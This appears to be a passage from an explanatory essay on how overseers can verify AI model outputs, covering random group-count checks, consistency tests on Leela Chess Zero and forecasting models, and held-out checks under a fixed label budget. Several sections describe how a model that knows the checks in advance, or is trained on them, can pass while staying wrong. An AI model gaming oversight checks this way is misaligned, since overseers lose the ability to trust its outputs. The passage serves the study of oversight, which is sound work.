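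Multiplying whole numbers needs no second test. The inputs wrap around at a fixed limit, so the consistency rule includes a correction that contains one of the true factors. A program that doubled every product would get this correction wrong.

*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that a few random tests can be enough to check linearity, because a function that is far from linear must break the rule *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for many pairs of inputs. But a few random tests will probably miss an isolated error. If *f* differs from a linear function at one input in a million, a random test has only about a three-in-a-million chance of involving that input. Most questions that overseers care about also lack this structure. For example, adding up two patients' diagnoses doesn't tell an overseer whether a third patient is ill.

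### Counts over groups drawn late

Overlapping groups can provide some of the structure that ordinary labels lack. Suppose a statistical agency knows the true answers for a million people but will release only exact counts for groups. By the coin-weighing formula, an overseer would need about 100,000 counts to work out every label, but far fewer to check labels a model has already submitted.

The overseer draws a random group, including each person with a probability of one half, and compares the model's count for that group with the true count. If the labeling contains any error, the counts will differ with a probability of at least one half. This is because, once everyone else in the group has been drawn, adding a mislabeled person changes the difference between the counts by one, so the counts can't match both with and without that person. A wrong labeling therefore has less than a one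 in a million chance of passing 20 such checks.

Checking counts for random groups works even for very rare errors. Suppose a model makes five false positives and five false negatives in a million cases. Its count for a random group is right only if the group contains equal numbers of each, which happens about 25% of the time. Checking five groups exposes the errors with 99.9% probability, whereas an audit of individual cases needs about 259,000 checks to reach 95%.

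The model must submit its labels before the overseer draws the groups. Twenty counts provide at most about 400 of the million bits needed to specify the labels, so an enormous number of wrong labelings match all 20 counts, and a model that knew the groups in advance could submit one of them. If the overseer draws the groups afterward, the guarantee holds however the model chose its labels. The spot-check and anchor formulas depend on unpredictable draws for the same reason.

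In practice, overseers rarely have exact counts for arbitrary groups, and noise in the counts quickly weakens the method. If a model makes five false positives and five false negatives, its count for any group is off by at most five, so an overseer who knows the true counts only to within ten cannot detect these errors.

### Testing superhuman models for consistency

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing models that may know more than people do against consistency rules that people can verify. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

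Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The rating should stay the same when someone rotates a board without pawns, swaps the two players' positions, or plays the only legal move. It should hardly change after the program's own recommended move.

| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
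|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the players | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

These figures give a minimum number of errors. Swapping the players changed the rating by more than 0.05 in about 1,600 pairs, and in each pair at least one rating must be off by more than 0.025. The figures don't give a maximum, because the program could be equally wrong about both positions in a pair. A deliberate search found up to nine times as many violations as random sampling, so a low rate on random positions doesn't show that violations are hard to find.

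Forecasts allow researchers to compare consistency with accuracy once the events have happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event and its negation with forecasts *p* and *q*, it is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* + *q* = 1 and about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%. They compared the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Across forecasters that did at least as well as always answering 50%, some checks, notably those on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with this score, while others gave little information.

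A model can be consistent by ignoring the question. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 small models that assign probabilities to a given set of answers, using 50 rules of probability and choice. The best scored 83.9 out of 100 for coherence. A reference model that ignored its input and gave every available answer the same probability scored 89.4, but its accuracy was 39.8%, the level of chance. The reference model always satisfies the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, because it gives each 50%. Most of the tested models failed this rule badly, and none scored above 32.5 on it.

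More capable models can also be consistent and wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, with variations such as rewording each question or reordering its options. Sixty percent of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8, a common threshold for accepting an answer. The model gave the same wrong answer to every version in 77.7% of these cases.

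Consistency was still informative, since about 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 5.8% of the consistent ones. But 90% of answers were consistent, so most of the errors were in consistent answers. Accepting only those answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Asking a second model would not have found many of the remaining errors, because the two models made the same mistakes 3.54 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

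Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labeled sample before relying on consistency in a new field. If 5.8% of the accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of about 50 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one error, according to the spot-check formula.

### Checks kept out of training

A consistency check becomes weaker evidence once developers train or adjust a model to pass it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks itself related questions and adjusts its answers to remove inconsistencies. An overseer who looked only at the checks it was adjusted to pass would have seen it become more consistent, but it did not improve on other checks, and its forecasts did not become more accurate.

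The effect of training on a forecaster's consistency depends on the method. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a training method that improved both the Brier score and every measure of consistency on questions published after the underlying model's release. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports mixed effects from using reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast. Guaranteed betting profits from inconsistent forecasts fell by 15% overall, so a single consistency score would have hidden a 46% rise in the profits from inconsistent forecasts of an event and its negation.

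Held-out checks, which developers never use in training, avoid this problem only as long as the results don't guide development. Suppose a wrong model has a 5% chance of passing a held-out check. If developers test 20 independent wrong models and keep any that passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the overseer would need either a check that each wrong model has only about a 0.25% chance of passing, or a new check for the final model.

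Keeping tests secret can also make models harder to compare. Feng fixed every test in advance so that all models would face the same ones, which makes their scores comparable but lets developers train on the tests. Using new tests for each model makes them harder to prepare for, but small differences between models become less meaningful.

### How the three views would spend a limited budget

Suppose an overseer can afford 100 trusted labels. If a good fit usually recovers the right labeling, few wrong candidates survive varied aggregate checks, so a modest number of trusted labels on random cases should be enough. The overseer would use them mainly to choose between a labeling and its reverse. If one of the two is correct on about 80% of cases, a majority vote over 11 of these labels picks it about 99% of the time. The overseer could spend the rest of the money on counts for more groups,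 preferably groups that differ from one another.

If the learner follows the most salient feature, random anchors are wasteful. When a feature agrees with the truth in 95% of cases, an overseer needs 59 random anchors for a 95% chance of seeing the two differ, but only one anchor if it is chosen from the cases where they conflict. The overseer can also test for reliance on the feature without any labels, for example by removing a professor's opinion from the prompt and counting how many answers change. Both methods require someone to think of the feature first, so random anchors are the only protection against a feature that nobody has suspected.

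If a capable learner fits the checks themselves, the accuracy and timing of the labels matter more than their number. The overseer should draw the cases after the model has answered, include hard ones, and investigate each thoroughly enough to avoid common human mistakes. A few such labels are more useful than many less careful ones that share the same errors.

The views conflict most over whether to train on the labels. The first two are reasons to do so, because each label can rule out wrong labelings or correct a model's reliance on the wrong feature, while the third is a reason to hold labels back. An overseer who is unsure could train on 41 of the 100 labels and keep a random 59 to test the finished model. If the model got all 59 right, the overseer could reject an error rate of 5% or more, with a 5% risk of being wrong, whichever view was correct.

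This conclusion covers only cases whose answers someone can establish. If investigators can't settle three of the 59, the overseer has to allow that the model may be wrong about all three, however well it did on the other 56.
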